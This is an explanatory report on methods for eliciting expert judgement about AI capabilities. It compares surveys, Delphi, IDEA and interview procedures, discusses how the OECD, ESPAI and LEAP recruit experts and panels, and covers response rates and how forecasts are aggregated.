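# Eliciting expert judgement about AI capabilities: methods, incentives and response rates

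## What experts are asked about AI capabilities, and why

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgements about something uncertain, usually as numbers. Governments and researchers use it when measurements are sparse or missing and a decision cannot wait for better ones. The organisers choose the experts, ask them set questions, record how unsure each expert is, and combine the answers into a single estimate, or into two or three if the field has split into schools of thought. Many organisers also collect the experts' reasons. The technique, also called structured expert judgement, predates the current interest in AI and has its own methodological literature. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) applied it to AI, explain that a carefully managed process should reduce individual experts'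 bias and the distortions that arise when experts influence one another.

When the head of an AI company names a year for human-level AI in an interview, that is also an expert judgement. But nobody chose the speaker by a rule, the event seldom has an exact definition, and the interviewer rarely asks for a probability. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain that public debate about AI revolves around bold claims and rarely produces forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. Forecasts also depend a good deal on who makes them. The company leaders they cite predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but most of their expert panel rejected dates that early.

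### Assessment and forecast

Organisers ask AI experts for two kinds of judgement, assessments and forecasts. In an assessment, experts rate what current systems can do. For example, they might judge whether today's AI could answer a given question from an adult numeracy test. In a forecast, they estimate when AI will acquire a capability, or how likely AI is to have it by a given year.

One questionnaire can cover both current and future capabilities. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people attending three AI conferences in 2018. The median estimates of the share of paid human tasks that AI could feasibly automate were 21.5% at the time, 40% five years later and 60% ten years later. Nobody had measured the first figure, and doing so would have been enormously expensive, but engineers could in principle have worked it out in 2018 by going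 through the tasks. The other two figures depended on future research. Baret and colleagues make the same distinction for the OECD's work, which they call "not primarily a forecasting task" because current capabilities "should be knowable".

If two experts disagree about what AI can do today, at least one is mistaken, or they have understood the question differently. For example, a specialist in language processing may not have heard of an advance in computer vision, and a colleague can correct this by sending a reference. But two forecasters can read the same papers, understand the question in the same way and still reasonably disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2040.

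In practice, assessments of current capabilities are hard to separate from forecasts. For many tasks there is no finished product to try, so the OECD's 2016 pilot study asked experts to imagine a development team with one year and one million US dollars to adapt existing techniques to the test. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues that mainly collected forecasts, similarly told respondents to count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year. Such assessments include a small forecast of what a competent team could do in twelve months, which could in principle be checked, but only by funding a team to try.

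### Why ask experts when benchmarks exist

The obvious alternative to an expert's rating is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that researchers use to test and score an AI system. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* classes benchmark results as direct measures and experts' ratings as indirect ones, because experts are usually interpreting test results second-hand. It also acknowledges that direct measures are more objective.

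Baret and colleagues give several reasons why the OECD began with experts. Benchmarks often measured narrow tasks, and nobody had combined the results into broad abilities that would be meaningful to an education ministry. Some important human skills had no benchmark. Many benchmarks offered no comparison with human performance, which a ministry needs to decide which skills to keep teaching. The results were also scattered across a technical literature that changed quickly. The OECD ultimately wanted five to ten measures that non-specialists could read much as they read inflation or unemployment figures. A computer scientist who follows the field can at least try to translate the technical results into such measures.

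The OECD had experts rate AI on tests written for people so that AI could be compared with people. These tests are standardised and repeatable, and human scores already exist. However, a person who answers a set of reading questions correctly can probably read other texts too, whereas a machine's success on one task may not reflect any general ability. Several of the experts the OECD consulted raised this problem, and it remains when experts rate the AI instead of the AI taking the test.

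Benchmarks also become less useful over time. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too near the top for the test to separate them. Language models drafted most of the study and the researchers checked it, so the two-year figure is better treated as a rule of thumb. The researchers add that test questions have appeared in models' training data, which inflates scores.

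Even before models reach a benchmark's maximum score, results can rise faster than anyone can keep track of them. The research organisation METR estimates how long a software task, in hours of human expert work, an AI model can complete at a given rate of success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest such task at 80% success was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the institute began asking a panel how far the figure would rise by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the rise that the experts expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks. This is a problem for expert judgement as well as for benchmarks, because experts' knowledge of the state of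 the art goes out of date just as quickly.

Forecasts need a separate justification, since no test of present systems can settle what later ones will do. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts and its surveys of AI researchers, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' method that policy already rests on guesses about the future. A government deciding whether to speed up a technology or regulate it carefully is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, even if it never states the guess. Grace would prefer a trustworthy quantitative model where one exists, but otherwise she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding.

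Her other argument is that a survey can disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about it as a threat to human existence. This holds even if the forecasts have no predictive value, as long as the respondents are sincere and reasonably typical.

The main objection is that knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to predict its progress. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents, who are experts in AI research, may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. Sarma and colleagues add that no expert has a track record in predicting human-level AI, so it is hard to know how far to trust the probabilities they give. The objection probably has less force over short periods. In the OECD's pilot, experts felt surer about five years ahead than about ten or twenty, though this doesn't show that their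 five-year forecasts were more accurate. They could connect the nearer date to research already under way, and grant applications had accustomed them to five-year projections.

### The three main programmes

The OECD's AI and the Future of Skills project is part of its Centre for Educational Research and Innovation and grew out of the 2016 pilot. It has worked mostly with a core group of 10 to 15 experts, mainly computer scientists, who rated whether AI could answer questions from the OECD's own skills tests for adults (PIAAC) and 15-year-olds (PISA). It also asked experts to rate practical tasks from occupational examinations, such as a nurse moving a paralysed patient. Nearly all of this work was assessment, and the project has since moved towards benchmarks.

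The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) mostly collects forecasts. AI Impacts has run it since 2016 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The forecasts cover particular tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and two much larger milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents also judge how good or bad the consequences of advanced AI would be.

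The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, surveys the same people every month. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts: highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists, chosen as the kind of people policymakers would be inclined to consult. LEAP also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments on world affairs. The questions concern capabilities, adoption and social effects, for example the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. Because members stay on the panel, the institute can compare each person's answers over time. By the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters had answered the same question in both the first and the eighth wave, so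 a shift in their answers reflects changes of opinion rather than a difference in who responded. These two causes are harder to separate in ESPAI, which sends new invitations to recent authors for each edition.

Earlier surveys, going back at least to 2009, relied largely on smaller groups that were easy for the organisers to reach. The best known is probably the one Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025, first published in 2016). They also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but defined it as machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a much lower bar than ESPAI's "every task", so the dates forecast in the two surveys refer to different events.

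### Probability, median and cumulative distribution

Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that a robot will be able to fold laundry as well as a person by 2028, a 50% chance by 2032 and a 90% chance by 2042. Each figure is a probability, which can also be written as a number from 0 to 1. If her probabilities are accurate, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance will happen, so a robot that folds laundry this well in 2027 would not by itself prove her wrong.

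Taken together, her answers are three points on a cumulative distribution, which gives for each year the chance that the event has happened by then. If T is the year in which the capability arrives, the distribution is

F(y) = P(T ≤ y),

and here F(2028) = 0.1, F(2032) = 0.5 and F(2042) = 0.9. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall, since what has happened by 2032 has also happened by 2042. Subtraction gives the chance for a period: she thinks there is a 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 chance that the robot arrives after 2028 and by the end of 2032. The remaining 10% covers every year after 2042, and also the possibility that it never arrives.

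Her median year is 2032, the year at which her curve reaches 50%. If four other experts have median years of 2029, 2031, 2040 and 2070, the median of the group is also 2032, the middle of the five years in order. The mean is a little over 2040, because the 2070 answer raises it. If that expert had said 2170, the mean would be a little over 2060 and the median would still be 2032.

The word "median" has two meanings here. Within one person's distribution, it is the value that the person thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Across a group, it is the middle answer, and "the median expert" is shorthand for that answer, which may come from a different person on every question. The spread within each person's distribution is uncertainty, and the spread between people is disagreement. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation in LEAP's first three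 waves to uncertainty and about half to disagreement.

Experts' forecasts can also depend on a condition that is easy to overlook. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms even very good professionals across all mainly non-physical occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, at some time before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), which is approximate because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions. The overall chance reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

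### From invitation to published number

ESPAI's best-known result from 2023 is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. That result depends on a series of decisions, each of which can change it. AI Impacts first drew up a list of people who had published at any of six venues in the previous year. The choice of venues can affect the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that every forecast in their survey showed a statistically significant difference depending on which conference people attended. ESPAI, however, had used only two venues in 2022, and Grace and colleagues report that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

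AI Impacts then looked for contact details and wrote to about 20,000 people, offering payment and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% took part. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, and 1,714 answers went into the HLMI estimate. Some of these respondents were asked for a probability for a given year and others for a number of years for a given probability, and the two wordings produce systematically different dates. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%, though another way of combining the answers could have given a different year.

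The last step, reporting the results, also involves choices. In LEAP's early waves, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours by 2030. The panellists had seen a current figure of 2% when they answered, which makes the forecast a ninefold increase. The economists who supplied that figure later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%, so Murphy and colleagues describe the same 18% as roughly four times the current level.

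## Procedures for collecting expert judgement

Anyone planning an expert elicitation has to decide whether the experts may talk to one another before settling on their answers, and Baret and colleagues arrange the established procedures by this choice. At one extreme, experts answer separately and the organisers average the numbers (mathematical aggregation). At the other, experts discuss the question until they agree on an answer (behavioural aggregation). Other procedures combine the two.

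If experts never talk to each other, they cannot correct a colleague who has misread a question or share a result that only one of them has heard of. But discussion can lead to groupthink, where experts keep their doubts to themselves for the sake of agreement. They may also end up with a more extreme view than they started with (group polarisation), become more certain than the evidence allows, or give way to the most forceful person present.

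### Six procedures

The one-off survey is the simplest procedure. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone, without seeing anyone else's answers. The organisers then average the responses, usually giving every expert equal weight, and report how widely they vary. ESPAI uses this method to collect forecasts from thousands of researchers, too many to meet as a group. Because the experts never meet, nobody can dominate the discussion, but a respondent who misunderstands a question has no chance to find out, and the mistaken answer goes into the average. Long questionnaires also risk tiring respondents. When the OECD tried a large online survey on AI, most of the experts who showed interest and then withdrew cited a lack of time or interest.

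Cooke's classical method, which Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book, also keeps the experts apart, but the organisers test them. Each expert answers some "seed questions", to which the organisers know the answers or soon will, and the judgements of those who do well get more weight in the final average. The method depends on finding seed questions that test the right kind of expertise. AI researchers might do well on questions about how last year's systems scored on a benchmark without being good at forecasting 2040. Baret and colleagues add that experts may resent being graded.

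In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. Suppose five experts put the chance that current AI could answer a question about a chart at 20%, 30%, 70%, 75% and 80%. A facilitator reports the median, 70%, and the main reasons for the high and low figures, without naming anyone. The expert who said 20% learns that an existing system already reads similar charts, and moves to 65%. The expert who said 30% knows of the system but thinks its developers tested it on easier charts, so she explains this and keeps her answer. The facilitator can repeat the cycle until the answers settle. The experts can learn from each other's arguments without knowing whether they came from a famous professor or a doctoral student.

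Even when answers are anonymous, experts may move towards the median simply because it is the median. Each round also takes time, and people drop out. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a two-round Delphi on European AI policy with 29 experts, in which eight academics answered the first round and six the second. Summaries can also lose information. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) criticises Delphi studies and similar exercises for dropping the conditions experts attach to their answers, defining consensus inconsistently, and not showing clearly how the organisers condensed the experts' reasoning. For example, an expert's view that AI could do a task, but only with clean images, may be recorded simply as 50%.

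Some Delphi studies do not aim for agreement. The European study was a "policy Delphi", and its organisers used the first round to find where the experts disagreed most.

The nominal group technique brings experts together in person but keeps their estimates private. The experts write down an answer anonymously, discuss the question as a group with a facilitator, and then write down a second answer. The organisers average the second answers with equal weights. Experts hear each other's arguments without having to defend a final number in front of colleagues. However, the discussion is open, so a confident speaker can influence which arguments the group spends time on. Meeting in person also limits the size of the group.

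The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) uses a similar sequence, usually online. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how it works for estimates of AI risk:

1. Each expert studies the background material and makes a first estimate alone.
2. The organisers collect the estimates, pick out those on which experts differ most, and lead a discussion of the results and the reasons behind them.
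3. Each expert receives a summary of the discussion and makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates and show the result to the experts for comment.

The discussion in IDEA is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts need not agree at the end. In the version that Baret and colleagues describe, experts also answer seed questions, as in Cooke's method, and the organisers weight their estimates by how well they answer them. IDEA takes more of each expert's time than a survey, and its discussion can go wrong in the same ways as any other.

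The Sheffield method relies most heavily on the group. Experts usually meet face to face for a structured discussion led by a facilitator, and the group tries to agree on one answer. This suits questions that a number alone cannot answer. Experts can also defer to whoever knows most about a point, so the group informally gives more weight to the views of those who know more. But because the answer comes from open discussion, groupthink and dominant voices can affect it directly. Much therefore depends on the facilitator, who has to cover every issue, draw in the quieter experts, keep summarising to check that everyone has understood, and avoid steering the group or ending the discussion too soon.

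### Choosing a procedure

A few experts can hold a useful discussion, but a panel of several hundred can only fill in questionnaires. A long list of questions also favours averaging separate answers, because discussing every item would take too long. Complicated questions favour discussion, since experts may need to agree on what a question means before they can answer it. Discussion also suits a varied panel, where a roboticist and a linguist may use the same word differently. Averaging requires numerical answers, whereas a discussion can also produce the reasons behind them.

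The organisers have to consider their budget, which experts they can recruit and whether they need consensus. A ministry that wants a single measure of AI's reading ability needs consensus more than a researcher who wants to record where experts disagree.

These considerations often conflict, as they did for the OECD. Its adult skills test had a long list of questions, which favoured a survey. But many combined text with images, and the tasks from occupational examinations were complicated, which favoured discussion. The panel included specialists in language, vision and robotics, and the project also needed psychologists to explain what a task demands of a person. Baret and colleagues considered giving each expert only some of the questions, as ESPAI does, but doubted they could recruit the large sample this would need. They also could not divide the questions by specialism, because many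 required several specialisms.

### The OECD's sequence

In May 2016 the OECD brought 11 experts together for two days to judge whether AI could answer PIAAC's 113 literacy and numeracy questions and its questions on solving problems with computers. The experts received the material in advance and could send comments, but they gave their ratings at the meeting, where they could raise any difficulty. Of the six procedures, this was the closest to a facilitated group discussion like the Sheffield method. Baret and colleagues think the long discussion was necessary because the experts first had to work out what it meant to rate AI on a test written for people. But travel and accommodation were expensive, the format kept the panel small, and the experts had little time to think alone.

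By 2021 the pandemic had made such meetings impossible, so the OECD switched to a modified Delphi. It sent the PIAAC questions to 11 experts a week in advance and gave them two weeks to complete an online survey. The experts then saw the group's results and met online to discuss them, focusing on the questions they had disagreed on. Baret and colleagues report that these meetings lasted three hours, although the OECD's chapter on the education tests gives four hours for this one. After the meeting, the organisers invited the experts to revise their survey ratings.

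The OECD deliberately departed from the classical Delphi, in which experts communicate only through anonymous summaries, by holding an online meeting. Sometimes only one member of the panel would know of a system that could do a given task, and the OECD wanted that person to be able to tell the others directly. For the same reason, the experts could email the group at any stage, so even their first ratings were not necessarily independent.

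No expert changed a rating in the revision round, and the OECD dropped the option from later studies. Yet during the meeting, experts had explained many times how they would change their ratings now that they understood the task better. Baret and colleagues suggest that, having said this aloud, the experts may have felt that they had already revised their answers. The survey was also long, and it was impractical to press busy people to go through it again.

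The OECD in effect conducted a one-off survey and then held a group discussion about it, without the second round of private answers on which the Delphi method depends. Those answers should reflect what the experts have learned from one another, and because they are anonymous, nobody has to please a colleague. The OECD's numerical ratings came from before the meeting, so they still contained any misunderstandings that the discussion had cleared up. The experts gave their revised opinions only as remarks in front of colleagues, which the project team then had to interpret.

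The effect was clearest in numeracy. In the 2021 survey, five of the 11 experts thought AI would fail almost all the questions, while four were mostly positive. A single vote often decided the majority, and the published figures implied that AI had become worse at numeracy since 2016. In their written comments and at the meeting, however, the experts broadly agreed about what AI could do. They had disagreed mainly about whether to imagine a narrow system built for these questions or a general one that could handle any similar question.

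This explanation is plausible, but experts can also agree in a meeting out of politeness or fatigue. A second private rating would have helped to show whether they really agreed. If they did, the two camps' ratings should have moved closer together. Without it, readers have to rely on the project team's account of the discussion.

The failed revision round also affects the OECD's 2022 comparison of its small panel with a larger group. Twelve of its regular experts rated AI on science questions from PISA and then discussed the results. Another 33 experts completed the survey without contact with one another. On the easiest questions, the regular panel's average confidence that AI would succeed was 78%, against 73% in the larger group. The figures were 62% and 53% for medium-difficulty questions, and 56% and 45% for the hardest.

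The OECD concluded that discussion in a small group and a survey of a larger one give similar results. But the small group, the regular panel, had also recorded its ratings before its meeting, so the comparison is between two sets of survey answers and does not show what discussion adds. The answers were fairly similar, although only the regular panel had seen the questions in advance and had worked together on earlier assessments. The regular panel was more optimistic at every level of difficulty, and the gap was widest on the hardest questions.

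### Revision in recent studies

Experts revise their answers when the procedure makes it easy. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used the IDEA protocol in a two-hour online workshop on cybercrime to study what a language model's benchmark score implies about the harm it could help to cause. The benchmark, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking challenges and records the fastest human team's time for each. The researchers chose five of them. For each, they asked the experts to suppose that it was the hardest challenge a model could solve, and to estimate the chance that a criminal group with access to that model would succeed in creating malware. The experts knew that professional forecasters in another study had put the chance without a model at 25%.

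Experts had 15 minutes for each challenge: seven and a half to read the material and enter a first estimate in a spreadsheet, five to look at their colleagues' estimates and discuss them with a moderator, and two and a half to enter a final estimate. The researchers split the panel into two groups because some members' opinions tend to go unused in groups of more than five.

Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two of them could not attend. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question, which left seven sets of estimates. Two of these stop after the second challenge because the experts left after the first hour. The table shows each group's average before and after discussion for four of the challenges, calculated from the individual estimates in the study's appendix.

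| Hardest challenge the model can solve (fastest human time) | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 30.0% | 28.3% | 41.8% | 27.0% |
| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 43.0% | 41.5% | 27.4% | 27.7% |
| Unbreakable (123 minutes) | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail (244 minutes) | 51.7% | 58.3% | 33.5% | 33.0% |

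Experts changed 17 of these 24 estimates after discussion, though only six changed by five percentage points or more. The largest change came on the first and easiest challenge, where one member of Group B went from 75% to 30%. The other two members of that group had stayed within a point of the 25% baseline. The 75% was therefore probably a misunderstanding, which the discussion cleared up but a one-off survey would have left in the average.

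On the fourth challenge, discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from about 18 points to 25. Group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. Group B's two experts started at 35% and 32%, and both finished at 33%. Murray and colleagues report that each group had settled on its own line of reasoning. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a great deal. Group B thought that hacking challenges are tidy, isolated problems, unlike real malware development, and that few criminals would know how to use a model well.

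If all the experts had been in one group, they might have converged on a single figure, hiding how much it depended on who was in the group. Discussing this challenge cannot explain the whole gap between the two groups, since their estimates differed beforehand. But they had already discussed three other challenges, so these initial estimates were not fully independent. With three people in one group and two in the other, chance could also account for much of the difference.

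The experts still had different assumptions at the end, for instance about whether the model could solve a challenge every time or only once. Some also felt that ordering the challenges from easy to hard encouraged them to raise their estimate each time. Murray and colleagues recommend more detailed scenarios and more time. Even so, the workshop produced a second set of private estimates, which the OECD never managed to get from its experts. The OECD had asked them to reopen a long survey after their meeting, while the workshop's experts had to reconsider one number right after discussing it.

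A conventional Delphi can involve far more people. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) conducted one with 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 AI risks, giving detailed estimates only for those within their expertise. They explained their ratings, saw other experts' responses and could update their own in the next round. The researchers hoped this would remove disagreements caused by misread definitions and leave the genuine ones.

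The experts did not reach general agreement after three rounds. When they rated how vulnerable different parties are to each risk, they met the study's threshold for consensus in 81% of the cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". Repeating the rounds also did not fix a question that did not fit the rating scale. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems themselves, but the scale covered only harm to people and institutions. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to adapt the scale, but the experts interpreted the question in different ways, and the study's main figures leave out these ratings.

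These procedures take a great deal of expert time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an IDEA study with nine cybersecurity experts, who made their estimates in their own time and met once online, with superforecasters leading the discussion. The experts gave a separate estimate for every level of AI capability in every part of the model, and the process can take weeks or months. At a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants considered replacing or supplementing such experts with language models, because suitable people are scarce and the procedures are expensive.

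*Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a version of the Delphi method in which language models play both the panel, with a different persona for each expert, and the mediator who summarises the answers. Researchers can then repeat the exercise after changing a single piece of evidence, which would be very difficult with human experts. Participants at the workshop found it promising that simulated experts' estimates had correlated highly with those of human experts or with known values. But estimates can correlate perfectly with the correct values even if every estimate is twice as high as it should be. And if a single model plays every persona, the panel's members share the same training data and probably many of the same errors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people.

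### Interviews

All six procedures require the organisers to know in advance what to ask. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher starts from a list of questions but can follow up on whatever the expert says. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) used this method in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* to study what researchers expect to happen if AI systems take over AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, in August and September 2025. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had 14 core questions about how the automation might proceed, how companies would respond, the risks, and possible regulation.

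As in a one-off survey, no participant saw another's answers, but the interviewer could clear up misunderstandings immediately and ask for reasons. The interviewer also gave each participant the study's definitions when the terms first came up. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said more specifically that the difficulty was in telling good ideas from bad ones. A survey that asked only for the year in which AI will automate research would have missed this distinction, which may be the only thing that two people who give very different years disagree about. The interviewer often asked what evidence would change a participant's mind, and 22 of the transcripts include discussion of such evidence or of milestones to watch for.

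Interviews are informative because they are flexible, but this also makes their results hard to count. Field and colleagues report, for example, that limited computing power came up in ten transcripts as a reason for companies to keep their best research systems to themselves. The other 15 participants may have agreed without thinking to mention it. One researcher developed the categories alone, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. The team used Anthropic's language model Claude to classify participants' positions for the figures. According to the paper's summary, 17 of 25 participants expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use, but in the classified results only half of the 20 participants with a clear position expected companies to keep such systems internal. The two counts presumably come from different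 readings of the same conversations.

An interviewer can also influence the answers. The interviewer asked participants to compare their expectations with *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very rapid progress, before asking whether they expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors. The interviewer summarised the scenario for anyone who hadn't read it. Some participants may therefore have answered the later question with a vivid example in mind that they would not have thought of themselves.

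These problems matter less when researchers use conversations to decide what to ask in a later survey. For example, the organisers of the European policy Delphi tried out their questions at an expert roundtable in Brussels in October 2023, several months before the first round.

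## Finding experts and building a panel

Before using any of these procedures, organisers need a sampling frame, a list of people from which they choose whom to invite. To make one, they have to decide who counts as an expert on AI, since no licence or professional register settles the question. For ESPAI, AI Impacts counts anyone who has recently published at a leading AI venue. The OECD relied mainly on the opinion of experts it already knew. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute looks for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. A doctoral student with one conference paper therefore qualifies for ESPAI but probably not for LEAP, which can include economists who study automation, a group ESPAI leaves out.

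### Authors at leading venues

Author lists are useful because they follow a rule that outsiders can check. For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues took everyone who had published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. A year earlier, they had contacted only a random half of the recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML. The longer list of venues produced about 21,800 names. The researchers found 20,066 email addresses by searching the papers, other AI publications and other sources.

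The researchers contacted people in stages over less than three weeks. In early October 2023 they told everyone on their list that a survey was coming. On 11 October they invited a tenth of the list, as a pilot to test whether payment would raise the response rate, and they invited the rest on 15 October. Each invitation contained a private link, because an open one could have spread on social media and left the researchers unsure whose views they were collecting. They described the survey only vaguely in the emails, so that it would not disproportionately attract people with strong opinions about a particular topic, and promised to anonymise the results. Most recipients got four reminders, on 17, 20, 22 and 23 October, and the survey closed on 24 October.

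Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459. The survey received 2,778 responses. The published response rate of 15% is based on the working addresses. The rate is about 13% for the original list of names, which includes authors who never had a chance to answer.

A paper at one of these venues shows that someone has contributed to AI research, but not how much or how broadly. The list gives equal weight to the head of a large laboratory and a student who helped with one experiment. Respondents who answered a question about their own field had worked in it for a median of five years. Researchers at that stage may be closer to the experiments than their professors are, but they have seen fewer periods in which progress sped up or stalled.

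The rule also leaves out people who study the effects of AI without building it, and people who build AI but no longer publish, including staff at companies that keep their methods secret. How much this matters depends on the question. Someone who publishes machine-learning research is well placed to judge when AI will be able to fine-tune a language model by itself. But ESPAI also asks when machines could replace surgeons and retail salespeople. The answer depends partly on what those jobs involve, which machine-learning researchers may not know.

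### Referral by other experts

The OECD needed people who could judge several areas of AI and would work through a long survey, and it doubted that crowdsourcing would find them. For its 2022 trial with science questions from PISA, it used snowballing, in which existing members of a group suggest new ones. The core experts recommended 119 people. The project team found another 51 on the websites of laboratories and other organisations and in lists of conference attendees. The 170 people on the final list, 111 men and 59 women, came from 19 countries. The team also sought graduate students through the core experts and university forums.

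The team approached these people in two steps, using the foot-in-the-door technique. People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a similar, larger one, an idea Baret and colleagues take from experiments published in 1966. The first email briefly introduced the project, mentioned a survey, and asked only whether the recipient was interested in learning more. If a core expert had recommended the recipient, the email named that expert and offered an online call. Those who expressed interest received a second email with full details of the survey and any reward.

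| | Recommended by core experts | Found by the project team | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 119 | 51 | not known |
| Replied to the first email | 34 (29%) | 10 (20%) | 19 |
| Completed the survey | 13 | 5 | 15 |

Baret and colleagues point out that 77% of the experienced experts who replied had been recommended, and conclude that referrals are important. But 70% of those contacted had also been recommended, so about 70% would be expected even if referral had no effect. Recommended experts replied more often than the others (29% against 20%), but the difference was not statistically significant. If both groups were equally likely to reply, a gap at least this wide would still arise by chance about one time in five. Completion rates were almost the same, at 11% for the recommended experts and 10% for the others. Only the recommended experts were offered a call, so even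 a real difference in replies might have been due to the call.

Referrals saved the team a great deal of searching, since the core experts supplied most of the names. But people tend to recommend colleagues they know and respect, so the new members may share the core experts' contacts and outlook.

The trial also does not show whether the two-step approach worked, because nobody received a single, complete invitation for comparison. Of the 44 experienced experts who replied to the first email, 26 did not finish the survey. Fifteen of those who withdrew still wanted to meet the team and hear about the project. A short first email may therefore have attracted people who liked the subject but had no time for the task.

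Graduate students were much more likely to finish the survey, and they made up 15 of the 33 people who did. These 33 were less confident in AI's abilities than the OECD's regular panel, but the difference may partly reflect the students' inexperience.

### A standing panel

A panel that answers questions every month has to be recruited only once, so its organisers can put more work into the search. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues drew up separate lists for four groups of experts, and later added names to them to get enough participants. The table gives the main sources of names, the length of the final lists, and the number of panellists who completed at least one of the first three surveys.

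| Group | Main sources of names | People on the list | Panellists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Most-cited AI authors; lead authors of the papers that reviewers rated highest at NeurIPS and ICLR | 719 | 76 |
| Industry staff | Main contributors to leading AI models; technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million | 1,640 | 76 |
| Economists | Most-cited authors on AI, technology and growth; members of a standing panel of prominent US economists; speakers and attendees at conferences on the economics of AI | 773 | 68 |
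| Policy researchers | Research staff at think tanks working on AI | 881 | 119 |

The two columns differ slightly because Murphy and colleagues grouped panellists by their current jobs. A professor they found through a well-cited paper counts as industry staff if she now works at an AI company.

Murphy and colleagues used different rules for each list. For computer science, they took the 200 most-cited researchers. Citation totals favour older researchers, whose papers have had more time to be cited, so the team added the 100 with the most citations per year among those who had published their first paper within the previous 12 years. For industry, they identified the laboratories that had used the most computing power to train models or whose models ranked highest on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and looked up who had worked on those laboratories' latest models. For policy, they chose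 five researchers at random from each of 62 think tanks or AI programmes within them.

They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined the panel, and accepted referrals. They tried to avoid the weakness of snowballing by asking each person to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which led to 172 more invitations. Each referred person had to meet the criteria for one of the other lists or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for students and recent graduates).

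The resulting panel is much more senior than ESPAI's respondents. Its computer scientists have a median of 7,100 citations, and 41 of the 76 are professors. That seniority suits the aim of finding people a minister might consult. But citations measure past work, and someone who wrote an influential paper in 2014 may not follow today's systems closely.

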